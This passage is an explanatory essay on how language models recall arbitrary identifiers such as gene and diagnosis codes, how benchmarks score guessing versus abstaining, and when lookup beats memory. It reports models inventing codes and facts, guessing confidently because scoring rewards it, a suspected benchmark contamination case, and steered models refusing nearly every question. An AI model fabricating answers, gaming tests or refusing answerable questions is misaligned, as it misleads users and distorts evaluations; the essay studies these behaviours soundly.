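Even a close match in behavior is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different systems can make the same errors. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Falling accuracy in the fan experiment is compatible with both weakened links and growing familiarity. Only the separate measurements for studied and false pairs pointed toward familiarity. The experiment also tested memory for text in a prompt, so deciding between the two theories wouldn't explain how a model recalls a gene number from its weights.

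Models also learn from text that people wrote, so if people confuse related words or mention typical birds more often, a model can pick up these patterns without having anything like a human memory. This may be why Mistral and SOLAR treated typical birds differently.

Experiments on the reversal curse show that a model's behavior can be misleading. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which gave the models practice at predicting a name from the words after it. On invented facts about celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy in the reverse direction near zero, while two versions of the new training raised it to 45.0% and 86.4%. When the researchers never hid the names, accuracy fell back to zero.

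The improved models answered in both directions, as people do, but they had apparently learned each fact twice rather than storing it as a single two-way link. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the models' internal activity, a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries. The researchers found no simple transformation that turned one into the other, though they could not rule out a more complicated one.

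## Which kinds of fact can a model be expected to know?

Five properties of a fact do most to determine whether a model gets it right in recall from weights:

1. How often the training text states it, in the same language and direction as the question.
2. Whether the model can derive it from other things it has learned.
3. How many alternatives seem equally plausible to a model that hasn't learned it.
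4. Whether a near miss counts as correct.
5. Whether it changes over time.

A simple way to combine them is

chance of a correct answer ≈ c × (r + (1 − r) × g)

Here r is the chance that the model recalls the fact. It depends mainly on how often the training text states the fact. When recall fails, the model guesses, and g is the chance that the guess is right. A guess is more likely to be right when the model can derive part of the answer, when there are few alternatives, or when a near miss counts as correct. The chance that the answer in the training text is still correct is c. The formula is a way to organize an estimate and has not been fitted to experiments. It assumes that the model always answers.

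Suppose a model can recall a minor novelist's date of birth 30% of the time, and guesses when it can't. If the question asks for the day of the year, guessing adds almost nothing, and the model is right 30.2% of the time. If the question asks only for the month, the model is right about 36% of the time. If it asks for the century, the model is right 96.5% of the time, because even when it can't recall the date, it has a 95% chance of inferring the century from the novels.

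Birthdays don't change, so c is 1 in all three cases. It is lower for companies' chief executives. If 10% of companies replace their chief executive each year and a model's training text ends 18 months ago, about 15% of the names will be out of date, however well the model remembers them. Stability is the one property that favors registry numbers, which stay the same when gene symbols change.

How often a fact appears in training text can differ greatly from how well known it is in the world. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey research on facts that rarely appear in training text. They distinguish rarity of language, culture, specialty and time. In one study they cite, models accurately ranked US holidays by popularity but did much worse with important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Time can make a fact rare because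 the event happened after the training text ends, or so long ago that few web pages discuss it.

The survey describes other ways models lose rare facts besides having them overwritten by later text. Tokenizers split unusual names into many pieces. Training a model as an assistant can teach it to hedge about obscure subjects. The software that picks each token may also discard the least likely ones, which may include the right token for a rare fact. This discarding probably matters little for identifiers, since a model that gives the right token a probability of 1% would almost always write a different one anyway.

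### Ten facts compared

The table applies the five properties to ten facts. The percentages for the gene symbol and the ontology codes come from tests of GPT-4o, and the other entries are predictions.

| Fact | How often stated | Derivable? | Plausible alternatives | Near miss counts? | Changes? | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national capital | Very often | No | A few cities | No | Rarely | Almost always right | Prediction |
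| What the p53 protein does | Very often | Partly | Few, once the model knows related findings | Partly | Slowly | Almost always right in outline | Prediction |
| The meaning of HTTP status code 404 | Very often | First digit only | A few dozen | No | No | Almost always right | Prediction |
| A gene's symbol, from its name | Often | Largely | Several abbreviations | No | Sometimes | 98.7% right | Measured |
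| A common ontology code | Sometimes | No | About 18,800 | No | Rarely | About 15% right | Measured |
| A rare ontology code | Hardly ever | No | About 18,800 | No | Rarely | 0.3% right | Measured |
| The DOI of a famous paper | Often | First part | Thousands | No | No | Sometimes right | Prediction |
| The DOI of an obscure paper | Rarely | First part | Thousands | No | No | Almost never right | Prediction |
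| A software package's name | Varies widely | Partly | No fixed limit | No | Sometimes | Usually right if popular | Prediction |
| A private person's birthday | Never | No | 365 | No | No | 0.3% right | Prediction |

A capital city and a person's birthday are about equally arbitrary, and the difference in how well a model recalls them comes almost entirely from how often each appears in its training text. A larger model can make up for some rarity, as Smith and colleagues' formula implies, but no model can recall a birthday that is missing from its training text.

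The ontology rows refer to the Human Phenotype Ontology. "Common" means only that people have used the code to annotate a disease, so accuracy on the best-known codes should be higher than 15%. Newer models may do better on both kinds.

The predictions for DOIs are the least certain. The small model that Boudourides tested gave no correct DOIs, but the results did not separate famous papers from obscure ones. A famous paper's DOI appears in thousands of reference lists, which may be enough exposure for a large model, though most of those lists repeat it in nearly the same form.

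### Identifiers with a regular part

Many identifiers combine a part that follows a rule with an arbitrary one, and it helps to assess each part separately. In the HTTP code 404, for example, the first digit marks an error in the request, as it does in every code from 400 to 499, but nothing about the other two digits suggests a missing page.

The online archive arXiv numbers papers by year, month and order of arrival. A number that begins with 2504 belongs to a paper from April 2025, and the five digits after the dot give its place among that month's papers. Suppose the archive holds 3 million papers and received 25,000 of them that month. Identifying one paper in the archive takes 21.5 bits. Knowing the month provides about 7 of them, leaving 14.6, nearly as many as a gene's registry number requires.

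A model that has learned when a paper appeared can therefore get the first four digits of its arXiv identifier right and still have only a 1 in 25,000 chance of guessing the rest. A wrong guess will look convincing because it probably leads to a real paper from the right month. Some DOIs work similarly. The DOIs of recent *Nature* papers contain codes for the publisher, journal and year, followed by an article number that a model has to memorize.

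Diagnosis codes follow patterns at several levels. In the American version of ICD-10, codes that begin with R mostly stand for symptoms. R00 to R09 cover the heart and breathing, and R06 covers abnormal breathing. The last digit is partly regular, since 8 often means "other" and 9 often means "unspecified", but no rule explains why wheezing is R06.2 and sneezing is R06.7.

### Diagnosis codes from memory

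Bombieri and colleagues found that GPT-4 recalled 37.5% of the ICD-10 codes they tested. To save money, they tested only the 11,494 codes of up to four characters, out of 73,201 in the classification. The longer codes describe more specific conditions and are probably rarer in print, so GPT-4 would presumably have scored lower on the full list.

*Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) reports a more recent, less direct test. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, 93 clinical notes and asked it to find the heart and breathing symptoms in each note and give their codes. They compared its answers with labels from human experts. One prompt gave only instructions, so the model had to recall the codes. Another included a list of codes with definitions.

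| | Instructions only | With a list of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' symptoms that the model found | 92% | 86% |
| Experts' codes that the model gave | 71% | 89% |
| Model's symptoms that were right | 38% | 51% |
| Model's codes that were right | 29% | 58% |

The model gave more of the experts' codes when it had the list, even though it found slightly fewer of the symptoms they had identified. This suggests it had trouble recalling some codes from its weights. Bai and colleagues also saw it produce codes that don't exist, though they don't report how often.

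The 29% figure understates how many of the model's codes were correct, because only symptoms from R00 to R09 counted. For one note, the model listed I10 for high blood pressure and J44.9 for a chronic lung disease, which are the correct codes but name diagnoses. The second prompt also told the model to leave out symptoms that the patient denied having, so the list wasn't the only change.

The scoring was also lenient because it compared only the first three characters. A model that gave the code for sneezing instead of wheezing would have passed, since both codes begin with R06. The test therefore provides little evidence about recall of the final digits, which are the most arbitrary part of these codes. It also covered common complaints such as coughs, whose codes a model should recall most accurately.

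### Software package names

Programmers download ready-made code in packages, each with a name in a public registry. Many of these names are descriptive, so a model can often guess them, but the registry name sometimes differs from the name used in code. For example, Python programs refer to the popular machine-learning package "scikit-learn" as "sklearn", and to "PyYAML" as "yaml". A model that always gives the name used in code will sometimes recommend the wrong package.

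A model should usually get the name of a popular package right, because thousands of web pages repeat the same installation command. For a little-known package, it is likely to combine plausible words into a name that nobody has registered.

Models may invent package names more often than ontology codes. Bombieri and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes were real codes, though only about 0.4% of seven-digit numbers are. The model must mostly have been repeating codes it had seen rather than making up digits. With package names, a model can combine familiar words into a new name. These invented names can also do harm, because an attacker can register one that models tend to produce and fill the package with malicious code.

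### What the best models know without tools

The most recent results on general knowledge come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

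Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy and a net score in which each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, rather than among all questions. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

That share follows from the other figures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November 2026, with 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% of the questions wrong. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for two Gemini models:

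| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 2% to 4% | about half or more |

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it gave over four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, which had the highest net score, 54.

Models have improved considerably on both measures. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 got 39% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 got 49% wrong. Only three of the leading models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise in the highest accuracy from 39% to 68% probably understates the progress.

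A model's accuracy and its number of wrong answers can also change separately. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

Two other tests have less recent public results. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has 2,104 questions, half of them private. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 78.9%. That figure doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

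The other is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reported a best score of 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share k of all of them right, the score is

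F1 = 2k / (1 + a)

A model could therefore score 55.6 by answering every question and getting 44% wrong, or by declining 40% of the questions and getting only about 16% wrong.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the group tried to separate what models know from their willingness to guess. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their accuracy scores reflected both. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores now measure what models can produce when they have to guess, and almost all the remaining failures are wrong answers rather than refusals.

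A model can also score higher on a test if it was exposed to the questions beforehand. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

### Why averages mislead about rare facts

A test score is an average over the questions its designers chose. FACTS Parametric asks about facts that many users want to know and that Wikipedia confirms. About three quarters of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates, people, numbers or places, and the topics include politics, sports and music. Both tests deliberately favor questions that earlier models found hard, so they may underestimate how well models answer ordinary questions. But even a hard question about a politician is about something far more prominent than the registry number of a typical gene.

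A model's score can depend heavily on how a test chooses its questions. Suppose a model has memorized the registry numbers of only the most mentioned 1% of genes, which under Zipf's law would receive about 59% of all mentions. It will score about 59% on a test that chooses genes in proportion to how often people mention them, but only 1% on a test that chooses genes evenly from the registry. A researcher who works on little-known genes should expect accuracy closer to 1%.

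In practice, the gap in recall between common and rare facts is smaller when even the rare facts are fairly prominent. By Calderon and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 84% of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and about 60% from the least viewed without reasoning. Badhe and colleagues describe similar gaps in specialist work. For example, models may do well on standardized bar exams but invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. In one medical study, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's symptoms. That failure could come from poor reasoning as well as missing knowledge.

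A more useful report would group the questions by frequency and give the shares of correct and wrong answers for each group. Users could then look at the group that resembles their own questions.

### Estimating how often a model saw a fact

For some models, anyone can estimate exposure by searching the training text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has published the training text of its OLMo models. To estimate exposure to a gene's registry number, one could proceed as follows:

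1. List the ways in which people write the gene and its number, such as "TP53", "tumor protein p53" and "HGNC:11998".
2. Count the passages in which a name and the number occur close together. A search for "11998" alone would also find prices and page numbers.
3. Set aside exact copies, since a database line that many websites repeat helps less than varied text.
4. Count separately the passages that put the name first and those that put the number first, because a model may learn only one direction.

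How often a gene number appears in the training data means little without a comparison. In experiments with small models, the number of exposures needed to learn a fact ranged from a few to about a thousand, depending on the training. It is more informative to test the model on a few hundred other gene numbers with known counts and see how its accuracy changes with frequency. Its accuracy on numbers with similar counts is a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to know the one in question.

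Most developers of leading models don't publish their training text, and published text can become unavailable. Pythia-12B, one of the models that Bombieri and colleagues tested, was trained on The Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection that included a large share of PubMed Central. Its publishers had withdrawn the collection by the time of the study, so the researchers counted web pages instead. Other studies have used citation counts, page views or the number of biomedical articles that contain a code.

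Such counts only approximate what a model saw in training, because developers filter the text they collect, remove duplicates and may train on some sources more than once. A code's presence in a public registry is also weak evidence that a model can recall it. The Gene Ontology's own file lists every code, so a model that learned mainly from this file should know obscure codes about as well as common ones. Accuracy instead rose with a code's frequency on the web, so Bombieri and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the codes largely from other text.

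## When is it better to abstain than to answer from memory?

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues combined the two in a scoring rule with a threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

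q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t.

GPT-4o recalled about 9% of the codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology. If it had no idea which ones it knew, each answer would have these expected scores:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
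|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.82 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.64 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.10 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering would break even only if the penalty for a wrong code were about a tenth of a point. A wrong code that belongs to a different condition can easily do more harm than that.

The 9% is an average, though. A model that could pick out exactly the codes it recalls would answer only those and score 0.09 points per question at any penalty. Imperfect selection can still beat abstaining when the penalty is small. Suppose the model answers 10% of the questions and gets 80% of those right. It scores 0.06 points per question if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.02 if it loses 3, and −0.10 if it loses 9.

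### How test scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models set the threshold at zero, because they score a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply with factual errors. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and which models to release, so, Kalai and colleagues argue, the scores favor models that guess.

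They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the models the questions as usual, then again with the instruction to always make a best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

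In the ordinary test, o4-mini gave more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave more correct answers. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Its extra guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, so declining those questions was the better choice at any threshold above 0.09.

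Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the test question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams that deduct points for errors.

To show how scoring affects the choice of methods, they tried a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

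| | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

This check would have lowered all four models' scores on an ordinary leaderboard, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. But GPT-5 withheld only one correct answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. The check would raise all four models' scores if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half a point.

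When the questions stated the penalty, the check raised every model's score. This held even with no penalty, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, the models weren't cautious enough even when told the penalty. All four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections to the argument

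Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the question. An invented meaning for an acronym usually matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and a model would have to judge how much an error matters if the user doesn't specify it.

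Human ratings, like test scores, encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train models, so changing how tests are scored would leave this incentive in place.

The evidence for the argument is also indirect, because the experiments show which behavior the tests reward but don't show how developers would train models if the tests changed. GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions even though leaderboards gave it no credit for abstaining, so at least one developer was willing to accept the lower score.

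Penalties can create a different problem by rewarding models that hardly ever answer. *AA-Omniscience* reports that a model that abstained from every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models first tested. Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A low hallucination rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of questions a model gets right.

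### Have tests and laboratories changed their scoring?

Some evaluations penalize wrong answers. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told to answer only if they are confident, and they lose a point for each wrong answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, includes a "net score" that works the same way. Both correspond to a confidence threshold of 0.5, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than zero but not right for every purpose.

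Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A model might answer half of the questions correctly and decline the rest. If it guesses on another 1% of the questions and is right every time, its index score rises by 0.1 points. If it is wrong every time, its hallucination rate rises by 2 percentage points, because that rate is measured only over the half it didn't get right, and its index score falls by 0.1 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. For a model that answers only 20% correctly, the threshold drops to about 38%.

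The index also gives 10% weight to the expert exam HLE-Diamond, which counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess there still scores the same as no answer.

### Can a model tell that it does not know an identifier?

GPT-5-mini could partly predict which questions it would get right. It was right on 43% of the SimpleQA questions it answered when it could abstain, compared with about 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. But 43% is below the 50% threshold for the mildest of the three penalties in the first table, so it answered too often even for that penalty.

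Research on models' inner workings suggests why they misjudge what they know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

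They found one feature that was active almost only for known entities of all four types, and another that was active for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the first, and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, and in one example it refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

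Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a known-entity feature that suppresses this default, so the model answers. A question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, doesn't activate the feature, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

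The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity feature may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

This mechanism is badly suited to arbitrary identifiers. TP53 is one of the best-known genes, so its name should strongly activate any known-entity feature, whether or not the model can recall its identifier, 11998. The model might refuse more often when asked about an obscure gene. If so, models would be especially likely to invent identifiers for familiar things when people seldom write those identifiers down.

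Nobody has shown this for gene numbers, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test it directly. They classified whole entities rather than single facts and discarded entities that fell between their two groups.

It is less clear whether models also have a signal for a particular missing detail. Ferrando and colleagues found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predicted wrong answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found features for the language of refusal, such as apologies and polite hedges, but none that marked a made-up answer. A sparse autoencoder can miss signals that a model has, so this result doesn't show that the signal is absent.

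### Training models to abstain

Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward abstention. The model tries several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

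However, a fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold, and a doctor may need a higher one than someone doing a crossword. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, using the same penalty of t/(1 − t). Another group had tried this earlier and failed because their model behaved the same way whatever the threshold.

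He and colleagues traced much of the failure to a step in a common training method. The method compares a group of answers to the same question by subtracting their average score and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong:

| | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 and −1 | 1 and −9 |
| After subtracting the average | 1 and −1 | 5 and −5 |
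| After dividing by the standard deviation | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The division erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, so He and colleagues left it out. Without it, very large penalties would have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down all the scores at high thresholds. This scaling doesn't change the best decision.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

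If the averages are treated as one pool of questions, the model's caution reduced wrong answers from about 26% of all questions to 10%, but it also reduced correct answers from about 55% to 41%. The model therefore withheld about 14 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 16 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses 9 points, but not if it loses half a point. When the prompt set the threshold to zero, the model was almost as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way, so the training had not damaged what it knew.

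The method worked much worse on rare facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger model with 30 billion parameters got 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer. With thresholds from 0 to 0.9, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the threshold by 0.37 on average. This implies that the answers it chose to give were right only about 9% of the time, hardly better than when it had to answer. It declined more questions than a model without the training, and so gave fewer wrong answers, but it had barely learned which questions to decline. Another method, which trains models to state their confidence, had the same average shortfall.

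He and colleagues suggest that models fail on such questions because they lack the facts, so a confidence threshold has few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. That explains the low accuracy, but not why the model couldn't identify the 8% it got right. Perhaps many of those were lucky guesses. The training questions may also have included too few obscure facts for the model to practice on. GPT-5-mini separated known from unknown facts much better on a similar test, so stronger models may not share this weakness. Neither test consists mainly of questions about registry numbers, which could be even harder to judge.

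A model can sometimes abstain from a whole category of questions instead of assessing each one separately. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate which of its answers are reliable. Developers could apply this to identifiers by training or instructing a model never to give phenotype codes from memory. For GPT-4o, this rule would withhold the 9% of codes it gets right and prevent the errors on the other 91%.

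### Formats that force a guess

A model can abstain only if the required format allows it. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. The birthday question that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times may have had a similar problem, because the question specified only a date format.

Software can impose the format more strictly. Suppose a program asks a model to fill in a gene record and accepts only "HGNC:" followed by digits as the registry number. Some programs enforce such a rule by blocking every token that would break it. The model then has to write a number even if it would have given "unknown" a probability of 95%, and readers will see a normal-looking entry. The remedy is to allow an empty field and tell the model that leaving it empty means it doesn't know the number.

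### Partial answers

A question often asks for several things, and the model may know only some of them. Suppose a user wants the title and DOI of a paper, and the model is 90% likely to get the title right but only 5% likely to get the DOI right. With a threshold of 0.75, each correct item earns 1 point and each wrong one costs 3:

| Response | Title | DOI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and DOI | 0.60 | −2.80 | −2.20 |
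| Title only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the title and leaving the DOI blank is better than both alternatives. The user can identify the paper from its title, whereas a wrong DOI may lead to a different paper. In Boudourides's test, GPT-4.1 mini left most of the DOIs blank, but it should have left the rest blank too.

For some facts, a model can give a less precise answer instead of omitting the item. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30." Similarly, a model that has forgotten the final digit of the ICD-10 code for wheezing can still give R06, because the code is partly structured. This doesn't work for a purely arbitrary number, since a user can learn almost nothing about a gene from the first three digits of its registry number.

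Another option is to give the full code with a warning that it may be wrong. This helps a user who will check it. But Kalai and colleagues note that some people disregard such warnings, and in those cases it may be better to withhold the answer. The warning is also easily lost when someone copies the code into a spreadsheet.

Tests rarely reward partial answers. *AA-Omniscience* gives them zero points, the same as abstaining. If the correct energy content of a fuel is 24.8 and the model answers 25, it scores zero, although many users would find that answer useful.

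## When is it better to look a fact up?

A model can look up a gene's registry number without remembering any of its digits. It needs only the gene's name or description to find the record, and it usually recalls these well. The record supplies the 15.4 bits missing from the model's weights, and the model copies the number from its context.

Identifiers suit retrieval for other reasons too. The registry determines which number is right, whereas sources can disagree about what a gene does. The numbers are meant to stay the same, so an old copy of the registry remains useful. The registry is also small. If each gene's name, symbol and number together took 60 characters, the human catalogue would take less than 3 megabytes.

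But a lookup costs time and money, and it can return the wrong record.

### Adding lookup to the choice

Under the scoring rule for abstention, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a penalty, L. Let q be the chance that the model is right from memory. A lookup leads to a correct answer with probability s and to a wrong one with probability e, and it costs k points. In the remaining cases it finds nothing, and the model says "I don't know". The expected scores are:

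- answering from memory: q − (1 − q) × L
- looking it up: s − e × L − k
- abstaining: 0

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar choice as a comparison of losses. Reading a source is worthwhile if the total loss, counting both the resources used to read it and the loss expected afterwards, is lower than the loss expected from acting immediately.

These made-up but plausible figures compare a national capital with the registry number of a little-known gene. From memory, the model is right about the capital 99% of the time and about the gene number 2% of the time. A lookup gives the right capital 99% of the time and a wrong one 0.5% of the time. It gives the right gene number 90% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time. Each lookup carries a penalty of 0.02 points.

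| | Wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 9 | Costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, from memory | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Capital, looked up | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Gene number, from memory | −0.96 | −8.80 | −29.38 |
| Gene number, looked up | 0.84 | 0.52 | −0.32 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the capital, answering from memory is best until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 4 points, and above that it is better to look it up. For the gene number, answering from memory is never best. Looking it up is best up to a penalty of 22 points, and above that the model should abstain.

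These limits depend heavily on the quality of the search. If the lookup gave the right gene number only 70% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time, abstaining would be better at any penalty above about 2.7 points.

### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of when a model should look a fact up instead of relying on memory. The researchers wrote roughly 14,000 questions from Wikidata entries and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. A version of GPT-3 answered each question from memory, then again with a Wikipedia paragraph that a search program had picked.

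| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, and for only 14% of those where it introduced an error. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while memory alone was as good or better for popular ones.

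Mallen and colleagues therefore searched only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of question. Their best system scored 46.5%, which was 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. A system that always chose correctly between memory and the paragraph would have scored 51%, based on the figures in the table.

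A subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model remembers its identifier. With a single threshold based on page views, a model might rely on memory for the registry number of TP53 because the gene is famous. A separate threshold for registry numbers would avoid this by sending nearly all such questions to the search program.

De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) directly tested lookup on codes in *Large language models as medical code selectors*. They gave 33 models 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, such as the phrase for "drug use", and asked them to choose a code for each from the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories. A search engine that compares meanings supplied 10 to 200 candidates from 73,563 labeled terms.

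The researchers gave each model an F1 score from 0 to 1, which falls when the model gives a wrong code, or no code when the list contains a right one. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without the list. When the models were given the list, 28 of the 33 scored above 0.8, the best reached 0.87, and most models almost never invented codes.

Most of the score came from the search engine. A program that always took the search engine's first result, without using a language model to choose, scored 0.80. The best model scored only 0.07 higher.

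### Do models search when they need to?

In both studies, the researchers' software ran the searches. A chatbot with a search tool has to decide for itself whether to search, and some models often skip a search they need.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about well-known facts, and half were about news from November 2025, which was probably too recent to be in the models' training text. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the questions about well-known facts.

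Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it answered correctly 42 times, answered wrongly 20 times, and chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though it could have searched.

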